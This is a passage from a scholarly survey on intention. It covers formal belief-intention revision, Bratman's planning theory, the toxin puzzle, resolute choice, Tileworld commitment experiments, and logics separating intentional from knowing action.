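(P1)  (ψ, I′) is coherent.
(P2)  If (ψ, {i}) is coherent, then i ∈ I′.
(P3)  If (ψ, I ∪ {i}) is coherent, then I ∪ {i} ⊆ I′.
(P4)  I′ ⊆ I ∪ {i}.
(P5)  If I′ ⊂ I″ ⊆ I ∪ {i}, then (ψ, I″) is not coherent.
```

The result must be coherent (P1). The agent adopts the new intention if possible, even if it must drop every old one (P2). If everything fits together, it keeps everything (P3), and it adds no intentions besides the new one (P4). It drops intentions only when necessary, so restoring any dropped intention would make the set incoherent (P5).

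The *representation theorem* describes every method of revision that obeys all these postulates. A model here is a tree with one path marked as the actual one, and Mod(*φ*) is the set of models in which *φ* is true. A method obeys the postulates if and only if there are a ranking ≤ψ of models for each *ψ* and a selection function γI for each *I*, of the kinds described below, such that revising (*ψ*, *I*) by (*φ*, *i*) always gives the (*ψ*′, *I*′) for which:

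```
(1)  Mod(ψ′) = min( Mod(φ), ≤ψ )
(2)  I′ = γI( Mod(ψ′), i )
```

The ranking orders models by how plausible they are to the agent. Those that fit its current beliefs tie for first. Line (1) means that when the agent learns *φ*, it moves to the most plausible models in which *φ* is true. Line (2) means that the selection function then picks which intentions to keep. The account covers times only up to some fixed *t*, because otherwise a single formula might not capture all the agent's beliefs.

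Line (1) is the more interesting part of the theorem. It adapts a result that Katsuno and Mendelzon proved for ordinary beliefs in 1991. The hard part was ensuring that the ranking treats all the paths in a tree alike, so that strong beliefs remain independent of what the agent will do. Line (2) adds less, because the five conditions on the selection function simply restate P1 to P5.

### The shop is shut

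The kitchen robot intends to buy flour at time 1 and bake at time 2. It has no flour, so it strongly believes that it will bake at time 2 only if it has bought some at time 1. It doesn't know whether the shop will be open. Its intentions are coherent because it doesn't believe that they are impossible, and it weakly believes that there will be bread at time 3. Then it learns that the shop is shut:

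```
Old belief:   □₀( do(bake)₂ → do(buy)₁ )
News:         □₀ ¬do(buy)₁
Together:     □₀ ¬do(bake)₂
```

The news is compatible with the robot's strong beliefs, so it keeps them all and adds the news. It must now drop the intention to buy flour, and also the one to bake, because there is no path on which it bakes. It no longer believes that there will be bread, but it doesn't believe that there won't be any, since a visitor might bring a loaf.

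The result depends on exactly what the robot learns. In this logic, an action is possible if its preconditions hold, but it may also be possible when they don't. If the robot learned only that the preconditions for buying flour would fail, ¬pre(buy)₁, it would drop the intention to buy. But it could keep the intention to bake, and would then weakly believe that it was going to buy flour even though the shop was shut.

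Now suppose a neighbour might lend the robot some flour, so that it can bake at time 2 if it has either bought or borrowed flour at time 1. When it learns that the shop is shut, it drops only the intention to buy flour. P5 requires it to keep the intention to bake. Somebody then asks it to sweep the yard at time 1, and it adopts that intention too.

| What happens | Intentions | Weak beliefs that depend on them |
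|---|---|---|
| Before the news | Buy flour at 1, bake at 2 | It will have flour at 2 and bread at 3 |
| The robot learns that the shop is shut | Bake at 2 | It will borrow flour at 1 and have bread at 3 |
| It adopts the intention to sweep at 1 | Sweep at 1 | The yard will be clean at 2 |

The robot can't sweep and borrow flour in the same step, so it can't both sweep at time 1 and bake at time 2. P2 gives priority to the new intention, so the robot gives up baking. Its strong beliefs about flour and the shop haven't changed since it heard the news.

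In the second row, the robot believes that it will borrow flour but doesn't intend to, because borrowing is not in its database of intentions. The planner still has to turn this prediction into a step of the plan.

Revising everything at once can also give a different result from revising in two steps. In van Zee and colleagues' example, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then eat. It learns that it can't eat straight after the dentist, and decides to see a film at the time of the meal. If it considers both changes together, it gives up only the meal. But if it first revises its plans to fit the new belief, it may cancel the dentist to keep the meal, and then give up the meal to see the film.

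### Why the first version failed

In 2010, Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham published an earlier theory of joint revision, with its own postulates and representation theorem. Their test of coherence required only a path on which the preconditions of every intended action hold. Suppose the robot has enough money for flour at time 1 or a broom at time 2, but not both. On a path where it buys nothing at time 1, it can afford flour at time 1 and still afford the broom at time 2. Both preconditions hold, so the intention to buy both passes the test. The 2020 theory avoids this by using the preconditions of the whole sequence, and those for buying flour *and then* a broom are never met.

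The earlier theory let an agent store beliefs about what would actually happen as well as about what was possible. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (van Zee and Doder, 2016) shows that such an agent can pass the 2010 test and still have contradictory weak beliefs. For example, a robot might believe that the yard will be wet at time 1, believe that it can't sweep at time 2 if the yard is wet at time 1, and intend to sweep at time 2. It can pass the test because the precondition for sweeping may hold on some other path. But its weak beliefs, which add the assumption that it will sweep, imply that the yard will be both wet and dry at time 1. In the 2020 theory, coherent intentions always give consistent weak beliefs.

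The logic also had problems. *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions* shows that one of its axioms was incorrect and that no finite proof system could capture it completely. Van Zee and Doder add that the 2010 representation theorem doesn't hold for beliefs about what is possible or necessary, the beliefs that planning most depends on. Icard and Pacuit also co-wrote the 2020 paper.

### Plans that have lost their point

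Suppose the shop is open, but the robot learns that its oven is broken and it can't bake at time 2. It wanted the flour only for baking, but P5 requires it to keep the intention to buy flour because buying it is still possible. The database contains the two actions and their times, but doesn't record that the robot intended to buy flour in order to bake. If the robot had instead held a persistent goal relative to a reason, it could have dropped the goal when the reason no longer held.

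Van Zee and colleagues deliberately left goals out, though they acknowledge that goals are central to revision. An agent that knew why it wanted flour could replace its plan instead of just deleting it. But the database would then have to do some of the planning, and they expect this to make old difficulties such as the frame problem more pressing.

Coherence can also depend on actions that the agent would never choose. In another example, Bobby can afford either food or cleaning equipment, but could buy both if it robbed a bank between the two purchases. If it adopts both intentions, it weakly believes that it will rob a bank. The proposed remedy is to give Bobby the strong belief that no possible future contains a robbery. This works, but it represents Bobby's refusal to rob a bank as an inability to do so.

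The same weakness appears when outcomes depend on luck. In *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (2024), Motamed, Alechina and colleagues describe Theo, who has five dollars and intends to go to a concert that costs five dollars. He then considers also buying a five-dollar drink there. He could do both if he stayed at home and a free ticket arrived in the post, which has at most a 1 per cent chance. The earlier test accepts this plan because success is possible. Motamed and colleagues instead require that some policy would achieve all the agent's intentions with a probability above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent, Theo can intend either the concert or the drink, but not both. Their account also allows intentions more complex than a single action at a single time, such as to keep trying something until it works.

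None of this measures how much is lost when a plan changes. P5 stops the agent from dropping intentions needlessly, and van Zee and colleagues compare it to a "parsimony requirement" in Grant, Kraus and colleagues' framework for revising mental states (*Postulates for revising BDI structures*, 2010). But P5 doesn't count intentions or weigh their importance, so if an agent has ten compatible errands and learns that an eleventh conflicts with all of them, it may keep the eleventh and drop the ten. Van Zee and colleagues describe a method that goes through the old intentions in order of time and keeps each one that still fits. This gives a definite answer, but a trivial errand early in the day can displace an important one later.

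If two agents each intend to do a job and then learn that exactly one of them must do it, either could drop out. Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, prefer to leave this choice open, so their method returns both solutions.

P2 is also hard to reconcile with Bratman's idea that intentions rule out conflicting options. Rosie's plans normally prevented a conflicting repair from even being considered, whereas the kitchen robot gives up its baking for any feasible new intention. Van Zee and colleagues assume that the planner has decided to adopt the new intention before the intention reaches the database. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means any resistance to reconsideration has to come from the planner.

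## When is it rational to stick to a plan?

The kitchen robot stops baking as soon as somebody asks it to sweep the yard. A designer who wants a steadier robot has to decide when it should keep a plan it could change, and people face the same question about their own plans. It is hard to say what a plan contributes. If the planned action is still the best option when the time comes to act, the agent could do it without having planned it, and if something else is now better, sticking to the plan looks irrational.

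*Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) illustrates the problem with a Ulysses who decides to go home and then passes a bar where his friends invite him in. If he can easily decline, it is unclear why he needed to decide beforehand. But if he predicts that he will give in, it is unclear how a decision alone could keep him out.

### Habits that pay

Bratman argues that it can be rational to stick to a plan partly because reconsidering takes time and may disturb other plans built around it. Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre rather than a piano concert, and finds that the theatre tickets cost more than she expected. It can be reasonable for her to go to the theatre anyway, even if she would have chosen the concert had she started afresh. Davidson, by contrast, compared an intention to an "interim report" and saw no general reason to act on it once the view behind it turns out to be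 wrong.

An agent can't work out each time whether reconsidering a plan would be worth the trouble, because that takes time too. Most people leave it to habit. Bratman proposes that such a habit is reasonable if its expected long-term effect on the satisfaction of the agent's rational desires is good enough. If she reasonably formed an intention, and reasonable habits have since kept her from reconsidering it, then it is reasonable for her to act on it. Bratman's theory is *two-tier* because he judges habits by their consequences and particular cases by whether they follow from reasonable habits.

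A habit of sticking to plans also makes it easier to coordinate. People are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who usually shows up, and an author can more easily justify the early sacrifices a book requires if she knows she won't drop it at the first excuse.

Rule utilitarianism has the same structure, since it judges acts by rules and rules by their consequences. It has a well-known problem, which Bratman names after the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. Suppose the rule "keep your promises" has good consequences, but someone has made a promise to a dying person on a desert island and would do more good by breaking it. If good consequences are the whole reason for having the rule, it is hard to see why she should follow it here, and Smart called doing so "superstitious rule-worship".

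The same objection applies to habits. Suppose the theatre-goer learns at the door that half the cast is ill, and it is obvious to her that she should now go to the concert, even counting the trouble of changing her plans. Bratman doesn't want her habits to keep her at the theatre, so he restricts his theory. She has to reconsider when a change is obviously worthwhile, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement, and her habits decide only the less obvious cases.

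This restriction weakens the theory less than one might expect, since people usually can't tell whether a change is worth making without doing the thinking that the habit saves them. But it means the theory offers little support to someone convinced she would now do better to abandon her plan, which is often when people most need commitment.

Bratman conjectures that designers of artificial planners don't need the restriction. A designer can build in the reconsideration strategy that works best overall, even if the machine will sometimes stick to a plan when changing it would obviously be better. This seems right for Rosie, the repair robot, which doesn't evaluate its own override setting. But a machine that could examine and change its own settings would face Smart's problem.

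### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a case where someone has an excellent reason to intend to do something but no reason to do it. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and after that you are free to change your mind.

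| At midnight | In the afternoon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You intend to drink | You drink | A million dollars and a day of illness |
| You intend to drink | You don't drink | A million dollars |
| You don't intend to drink | You drink | A day of illness |
| You don't intend to drink | You don't drink | Nothing |

You would happily put up with a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, and in both cases you do better not to drink. You already know this at midnight. You can't get the money and avoid the illness by intending to drink and planning to change your mind, because if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. You could give yourself a new reason to drink, for example by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, but the contract forbids this, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

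Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so people can't intend something just because they would be rewarded for intending it. They could if an intention were a command to oneself. Similarly, a large reward for believing that the moon is made of cheese would not help anybody believe it.

### A second glass of wine

The toxin drinker can't form the plan at all, whereas a plan to resist temptation is easy to form but hard to keep. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, imagines someone who enjoys wine with dinner but also wants to work afterwards. One glass does no harm but a second ruins the evening's work, so she adopts a policy of having only one. In the middle of dinner, however, she regularly comes to value having a second glass, just this once, more highly than stopping at one.

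The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports psychological research suggesting that such reversals are common in people and other animals, who often prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, but switch to the smaller, earlier one when it is close. Suppose our diner values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of hours until it arrives. The second glass has size 4 and comes at eight o'clock, and the satisfaction of a good evening's work has size 10 and comes at ten.

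```
              second glass            evening's work
noon          4 / (1 + 8) = 0.44      10 / (1 + 10) = 0.91
8 p.m.        4 / (1 + 0) = 4.00      10 / (1 + 2)  = 3.33
```

Her preference changes at twenty to eight, although she has learned nothing new. If she instead discounted each option's value by the same percentage for every hour of delay, her preference would never change.

### Three ways of choosing

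A *myopic* chooser picks whatever plan she currently likes best, without asking whether she will carry it out, and chooses afresh at the next step. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan she expects to follow. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen (1990) traces this distinction to the economist Strotz. McClennen adds the *resolute* chooser, who adopts a plan and then carries it out, even if she would choose differently if she were starting from that point.

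They are easier to compare on McClennen's version of the toxin puzzle, in which the machine also checks that you won't later abandon your intention.

| Chooser | Toxin | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Would change her mind, so gets nothing | Plans to have one glass and drinks two |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that she wouldn't drink, so gets nothing | Goes to a restaurant with no wine, and misses the first glass too |
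| Resolute | Gets a million dollars and a day of illness | Has one glass |

The resolute chooser does best in both cases by the standards that each woman had when she made her plan. McClennen argues that Bratman should therefore accept resolute choice. Bratman defends steady habits partly because they help people coordinate, and the toxin puzzle is a problem of coordination between a person's earlier and later selves. McClennen does not recommend sticking to every plan, because both selves must be able to expect to benefit from the policy. The toxin puzzle meets this condition, since the later self has the million dollars as well as the illness.

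Bratman replies that by the afternoon the agent can only choose between a painless afternoon and a painful one, with the same bank balance either way, so drinking would be another case of rule-worship. McClennen's argument does show that it would be good to be the sort of person who drinks. But the reward doesn't show whether drinking is rational, because an eccentric enough billionaire could reward any disposition, including a disposition to do sums wrongly.

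Still, Bratman can't simply tell people to follow their preferences at the time of action, or he would have to recommend the second glass. According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman rejected both resolution and sophistication in a 1999 paper, because resolution is too rigid and sophistication can't explain why people should sometimes stick to an intention they no longer rank highest.

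### Resolutions and regret

Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) takes temptation as its central case. Holton defines a *resolution* as an intention formed to withstand contrary inclinations that the person expects to have later. A weak-willed person, on his account, gives up her resolutions too readily. She can do this without acting against her judgement, because temptation often changes her judgement first. A diner who resolved to have only one glass of wine may sincerely think, by the time the waiter arrives, that a second would be best.

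If she expects the wine in front of her to distort her thinking, she can rationally keep her resolution without asking whether it is still a good idea, even though she would drop it if she asked. This fits Bratman's restricted theory quite well, since she has a special reason to distrust her judgement. It doesn't help with the toxin puzzle, where the agent's judgement in the afternoon is clear and is the one the agent expected the night before.

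But sometimes people do reopen the question. Bratman thinks there is still a presumption in favour of the earlier policy, though a present preference for something else is normally enough to overcome it. He makes an exception when the agent knows that she would later regret following that preference and would be glad to have kept to her policy. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, describes this as anticipating how one will look back from the end of the plan.

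This *no-regret* condition separates the two cases. The next morning, the diner will be glad she stopped at one glass. Somebody who drank the toxin will regret making herself ill when the money was already in the bank.

A resolute chooser might not regret drinking the toxin, because she would not have had the money if she were the kind of person who wouldn't drink it. Whether she regrets it depends on whether she assesses the drinking by itself or as part of the whole plan, and Bratman and McClennen disagree about which she should do. The no-regret condition also requires some reason to prefer tomorrow's view of dinner to tonight's. Bratman's reason is that people who plan normally identify with how they will see things later. That seems true in the case of work and wine, but people can also wake up ashamed of having danced at a wedding, and it isn't obvious that they should not have danced.

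*Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (2017) criticises both Holton and Bratman. It proposes that a person who commits herself is doing something like telling a story, with her acting self as a character and a still later self as the audience. She expects her acting self to be "swept along" by the story. This may well describe how people keep resolutions, but a person can also be swept along by a foolish story.

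### Governing oneself over time

Bratman's second argument is that the diner's one-glass policy has a better claim to represent where she stands than her preference for a second glass tonight, because the policy organises her thought and action over months rather than for a single evening.

Bratman later came to doubt that this was enough. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) considers someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, but at the party thinks it would be better to have more. Drinking more would break the connection between her earlier plan and what she does now, while stopping at one would go against her present judgement. Either way, it is hard to see her as governing her own life, even though using willpower to stick to the plan seems a good example of self-governance.

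Bratman's solution is that she may also aim to govern her life over time. This requires her to be in control at each moment and to have intentions that fit together across time, much like those of successive generations building a cathedral. If she cares enough about this aim, then even at the party, her concerns taken together favour stopping at one drink. She can then stop without acting against what she cares about overall, and may revise her judgement about the second drink accordingly. Other aims can outweigh this one if they matter more to her.

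A simpler explanation would be that some people just value steadfastness. Bratman rejects this because he doesn't want self-government to rest on a bare concern for mental tidiness. Governing one's own life seems worth wanting. But if someone doesn't much want to, this argument gives her little reason to stick to a plan, and it isn't clear that she is irrational.

Sceptics such as Tenenbaum see no need for special rules about plans. They would say that someone who gives up plans too easily goes wrong only by failing to pursue her ends well. An example from John Broome, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, supports their view. Abraham sets out to sacrifice his son Isaac, as God has commanded, and turns back at the foot of the mountain. Obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither outweighs the other, so both decisions are defensible. Yet turning back is worse than never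 having set out, because by then Abraham has badly damaged his son's trust. That damage explains what is wrong with changing course, so a rule about intentions seems unnecessary.

A better test is Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight, and nobody is worse off for the change. Bratman holds that the young man governs himself at each moment but less fully over time. The sceptics seem right that one such change need not be a mistake. Clara, who has not booked her mountain holiday, could also switch to the sea. If she switched every morning, she would never go anywhere, but her desire for a holiday is enough to explain what is wrong with that.

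Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" is harder for a sceptic to deal with. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000, each applying slightly more electric current than the last. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up one more. At the top he would be in agony and would rather have stayed at 0, even though his preferences never changed and he followed them at each step.

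A plan to stop at 50 would save him, although when he gets there he will prefer to go on to 51, since the extra step does no noticeable harm. The sceptic can say that the man has good reason to stop somewhere. But the fact that he has already decided on 50 helps explain why he should stop there in particular, which gives Bratman at least a small advantage.

### Tiles and holes

Whether habitually sticking to plans benefits an agent over time is partly an empirical question, and computer scientists have tested it on simulated agents. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) describe a grid where an agent avoids obstacles and pushes tiles into holes, scoring points for each hole it fills. Objects appear and disappear, so a hole may vanish while the agent is on its way there, or a better one may open nearby. They hypothesized that the right strategy for controlling an agent's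 reasoning depends largely on its surroundings.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold and cautious agents in a simplified Tileworld. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured *effectiveness* as the points an agent scored divided by the points available.

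Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents could do better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, since they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or that a better one had appeared. Increasing the time needed for planning favoured bold agents.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to buy fuel and earned more for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. Her agents used the filter and override from the Rosie design. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The table compares the most and least committed agents at some of these rates. A larger *t* means stronger evidence that the gap between them was not due to chance.

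| Rate of change | *t* | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | No |
| 5 | 3.15 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | No |

The most committed agent did best, though not by a huge margin. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, then peaked and shrank. Pollack explains that in a slow world there is usually enough time to think, so thinking less gains the agent little. As changes come faster, time spent thinking does more harm, but so does missing a good opportunity. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

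Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no conditions where commitment was a disadvantage. The override may be part of the reason, since it lets a committed agent respond to important changes. The time taken by thinking may also have differed between the two sets of experiments.

These results support the upper tier of Bratman's theory. A habit of persisting can do better overall even though it sometimes leads to a worse action, and how strong the habit should be depends on how fast things change and how long deliberation takes. But a Tileworld agent's goal of scoring points never changes, so it faces no temptation, and it is never offered a reward just for forming an intention. The experimenter also fixes its degree of commitment, so it never has to decide whether to follow its habit when doing so will predictably lose points.

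## How do logics separate what is done intentionally from what is done knowingly?

An agent that sticks to a plan also brings about whatever the plan is bound to cause. The second man at the pump keeps going until he has earned his wage, knowing that he is sending poison to the house. He has decided to pump, but it seems wrong to conclude that he has also decided to poison anybody. Yet the simplest way of representing intentions with possible worlds implies that he has.

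### Intending whatever follows

Suppose an agent intends whatever is true in every world he has chosen and, as in Cohen and Levesque's theory, can choose only worlds he believes possible. Let *f* be "the cistern will be full" and *q* be "the house will have poisoned water".

1. The man has decided to fill the cistern, so *f* is true in every world he has chosen.
2. He believes that if *f* then *q*, so this conditional is true in every world he believes possible.
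3. His chosen worlds are all among the worlds he believes possible, so the conditional is true in them too.
4. Therefore *q* is true in every world he has chosen, and he intends the house to have poisoned water.

This is the *side-effect problem*. The usual example is a patient who intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt, but doesn't intend to be in pain. In the notation of Meyer and colleagues, a logic of intention should not contain this principle:

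```
Bel(f → q)  →  (Intend f → Intend q)
```

Cohen and Levesque accept the argument for what an agent chooses, but they define an intention as a kind of persistent goal, which the agent keeps until he believes it is achieved or impossible. Suppose the second man discovers halfway through the job that a filter in the pipe removes the poison. He carries on pumping, but he no longer expects poison to reach the house, so *q* drops out of his chosen worlds. He doesn't believe the poison has arrived, or that it never could, since somebody might still carry in a bucket of it. Poisoned water was therefore never a persistent goal of his, and he didn't intend it.

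This only helps if he does discover a filter, because whether a goal is persistent depends on what actually happens later. That dependence also caused the trouble with the robot whose memory a fault wipes. If the man never changes his mind about the poison, he expects it to arrive for as long as he is trying to fill the cistern, and once he believes the cistern is full, he believes the poison is there. Provided he is never unsure whether it has arrived yet, he meets the definition of having a persistent goal that the house will have poisoned water. Meyer and colleagues' simplified definition of intention adds only that the agent believes he will achieve the goal by some action of his own. The second man believes this too, so under that definition he intends the poisoning.

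The verdict changes again if the pump breaks beyond repair before the cistern is full. He then gives up *f* as hopeless and stops choosing *q* too, although he thinks poison could still reach the house some other way. So poisoned water was not a persistent goal. It is hard to accept that what he intended when he started depends on whether the pump would later break.

Logical consequences cause the same difficulty, because agents in this theory always believe every logical truth, so they never change their minds about what follows from what. A man who intends to fill an empty cistern with water will normally also intend it to contain some liquid. The definition exempts a few consequences, since a persistent goal has to be for something the agent believes is false. If somebody intends two windows to be shut and believes one already is, they don't intend that one to be shut. For the same reason,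 nobody in this theory intends a logical truth.

### Worlds that nobody believes in

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the third step of the argument fails. Each of an agent's belief worlds must contain one of his intention worlds, but an intention world need not be part of any belief world. So the second man may have an intention world, outside all his belief worlds, in which the cistern fills with clean water. The cistern then fills in all of his intention worlds but the poison arrives in only some, so he intends to fill the cistern without intending the poisoning, even if he always believes the poisoning will happen.

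A spare world cannot separate an intention from its logical consequences, because no possible world has a cistern that is full of water but contains no liquid. The bigger weakness is that the logic allows spare worlds without specifying who has them. A modeller could give the second man none, and the man would again intend the poisoning. A modeller could also give the third man a spare world where the household is poisoned without anybody pumping, and then the man wouldn't intend to pump, even though pumping is his means of killing them.

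David Sadek proposed a similar change to Cohen and Levesque's theory. In his version, which Meyer and colleagues call weak realism, only one of the agent's chosen worlds has to be a world he believes possible. He can then believe that *q* will happen without choosing it, though he still can't choose the opposite. Kaile Su and colleagues went further and replaced the set of chosen worlds with a list of preferred propositions. Agents then also need not prefer everything that follows logically from their preferences. The drawback is that a man can prefer that the cistern be full and he be paid without preferring that he be paid.

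### Joining the intention to the deed

A logic of intentional action has to connect an agent's intention with what the agent is doing at the time. Solving the side-effect problem, even perfectly, would only settle what the agent intends. On Monday, the third man intends to poison the household but hasn't touched the pump. Requiring that the intended result also happen isn't enough, since Chisholm's driver intends to kill his uncle and does kill him, but only by accident.

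In *The Logic of Deliberate Action*, Segerberg defines an action as a pair (*S*, *x*), where *S* is the set of the agent's intentions and *x* is the outcome. Each intention is to bring about an "event", which here means a set of possible outcomes.

```
Int α     α is one of the events in S
Real α    the outcome x belongs to α
□A        A is true of every action in the structure
```

His examples are closing a door and throwing a dart. Each time he throws a dart, he does the same thing in that he intends to hit the bull's-eye, but he also does something different because the dart lands in a different place. *S* stays the same while *x* varies. He is expert enough at closing doors that the intended result reliably follows.

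He offers two formulas for "the agent intentionally does α":

```
(1)  Int α ∧ Real α
(2)  Int α ∧ □(Int α → Real α)
```

Formula (1) requires only that the agent intended α and that α happened. It therefore counts the gunman whose stray shot stampedes the pigs as intentionally killing his victim. Formula (2) requires that α happen whenever the agent intends it. This excludes the gunman, who sometimes misses when there are no pigs to stampede, but it also excludes a fairly skilled thrower who hits the bull's-eye, because she sometimes misses too. Neither formula represents *how* the intention led to the outcome, which is what distinguishes the gunman's case from a good throw.

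Segerberg's approach handles logical consequences well, because *S* is a collection of events and need not include their consequences. Suppose an agent decides to give a friend a book for her birthday, and does so. It follows that the agent has given her a book or a record, but the agent never intended "to give her a book or a record". In Segerberg's logic, if β follows from α, then Real α implies Real β, but Int α doesn't imply Int β.

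At the pump, only the third man's *S* includes the poisoning. But the first and second men get the same pair, because they have the same intentions and outcome and the theory doesn't represent what they know. Segerberg acknowledges that his model is crude in this respect. The model also treats two intentions as identical if they cover exactly the same outcomes. If the modeller leaves out every outcome where clean water arrives, filling the cistern and poisoning it become the same event, and the second man again counts as intending to poison the house.

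Lorini and Herzig added *attempts* to Cohen and Levesque's framework to address the gap between intending and succeeding. According to Meyer and colleagues, their central principle is "can and attempts implies does", meaning that if an agent intends to attempt a feasible action, the action takes place. Expressing this requires one operator for actions that could happen and another for actions that do. If the third man strains at a handle that has rusted solid, he has attempted to pump but failed because pumping wasn't feasible.

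This principle is plausible for moving an arm or making one stroke with a pump. It is less plausible for hitting a bull's-eye, because an amateur can hit one but often misses when he tries. We could reply that a bull's-eye is feasible only on throws where trying would succeed, but that would make the principle true by definition, so it wouldn't explain anything about darts.

Rodenhäuser, in *Intentions in Interaction*, makes the connection even tighter. An agent can take an action only if it matches the next intention in her plan and she knows that its precondition holds. In his example, Jane knows that one of two drawers contains chocolate and the other contains a recipe book that looks much like a chocolate bar. She sees Ian take something from the top drawer. Since she knows that Ian knows where the chocolate is and intends to get it, she can infer that the book is in the bottom drawer.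 The inference is sound because Rodenhäuser assumes that agents never make mistakes or depart from their intentions. That assumption suits his aim of explaining what observers can learn from other people's actions, but it rules out cases like that of a man who sends poison to a house by mistake.

### Attitudes towards one's own choices

Semmling and Wansing's *From BDI and stit to bdi-stit logic* (2008) puts stit inside the scope of the attitudes, so that an agent can believe, desire or intend that *he sees to it* that something is the case. The logic represents each attitude by a collection of propositions instead of a set of worlds. It has three main rules:

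- Nobody believes, desires or intends something impossible.
- Anyone who believes, desires or intends *p* has the same attitude to "*p* or *r*", for any *r*.
- Nobody intends both *p* and not-*p*.

In this logic, beliefs and desires may conflict with each other. For instance, a man can want his pay and also want to refuse it, without wanting the impossible combination.

This easily solves the original side-effect problem. The second man's intentions and beliefs are separate collections, so he can intend to fill the cistern and believe that this will send poison to the house without intending to send it. But the second rule brings back the problem of intending logical consequences, including Segerberg's "book or record". Anyone who intends anything also intends that it will either rain or not rain.

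The third rule also misses some conflicts because it compares intentions only two at a time. Clara could intend to go to the mountains, intend to take the dog if she goes to the mountains, and intend not to take the dog. Any two of these are compatible, but she can't carry out all three. Meyer and colleagues note that requiring every finite group of intentions to be compatible would solve this, but that it is unclear what axioms would capture the requirement.

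They also note that the logic contains no axioms connecting the attitudes with what agents actually see to. Whether the third man pumps or walks away, he can intend to see to it that the house has poisoned water, and nothing further follows in the logic in either case. The logic can describe both the intention and the deed, but it has no account of acting intentionally.

### Three modes of acting

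Jan Broersen's *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011) was motivated by criminal law, which distinguishes several degrees of intent. Broersen set out to give a formal account of the two highest, acting *purposefully* and acting *knowingly*.

He uses a version of stit in which the result of a choice comes about one step later, at the next moment. We can call a moment together with a history a *situation*. Since the history determines what the agent is choosing, an agent who is uncertain about his situation may also be uncertain about what he is doing. This allows us to distinguish three modes of acting:

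```
[a xstit] q       a's present choice guarantees that q will be
                  true at the next moment
K [a xstit] q     a knows this, so a knowingly sees to it
I [a xstit] q     a intentionally sees to it
```

The first mode concerns the choice the agent objectively makes, the second what he takes himself to be choosing, and the third what he is choosing intentionally. K means "true in every situation the agent can't distinguish from the actual one". The actual situation is always one of these, so an agent does see to whatever he knowingly sees to.

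Meyer and colleagues, one of whom is Broersen, discuss three further axioms that we might adopt for knowingly doing something:

```
(A)  K [b xstit] q   →   K □[b xstit] q        (b is another agent)
(B)  K X q           →   K [a xstit] q         (X: at the next moment)
(C)  K [a xstit] q   →   [a xstit] K q
```

Axiom (A) means that nobody knows what others are choosing at the same time. If the man at the pump knows that the household is seeing to something, he must know that they would see to it whatever they chose. He therefore can't know that they are choosing to drink the water while he pumps, so even the third man can't knowingly see to it that they are poisoned. At most, he can knowingly see to it that poisoned water reaches them.

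By axiom (B), an agent knows something about the next moment only if he knowingly sees to it. This applies even to his knowledge that the sun will still exist in a minute. He counts as "seeing to" the sun's existence because this version of stit doesn't require that the result could have failed to occur. We can get a more natural notion of doing something knowingly by restoring that condition, so that he must also have been able to avoid the result.

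Axiom (C) means that an agent who knowingly brings something about will know afterwards that it is so. This is reasonable for the man at the pump, but it fails for someone who knowingly swallows a pill that will make her forget the last minute, since afterwards she won't know that she swallowed it.

Broersen treats side effects as an interaction between knowingly and intentionally doing something. The simplest rule with the right result is that whatever an agent does intentionally, he does knowingly:

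```
I [a xstit] q   →   K [a xstit] q   →   [a xstit] q
```

Neither implication holds in reverse, so an agent can see to a result knowingly but not intentionally. Such a result is a side effect of his action.

In a small model of the pump case, the actual situation is *u*, where the man pumps and the source is poisoned. In another situation, *v*, he pumps and the source is clean. The cistern ends up full in both, but the house gets poisoned water only in *u*. K is true of whatever holds throughout the man's *knowledge set*, the situations that are possible for all he knows. I is true of whatever holds throughout his *intention set*. The rule above holds if the intention set always includes the whole knowledge set.

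| | Knowledge set | Intention set | Sees to *q*? | Knowingly? | Intentionally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | *u*, *v* | *u*, *v* | Yes | No | No |
| Second man | *u* | *u*, *v* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third man | *u* | *u* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

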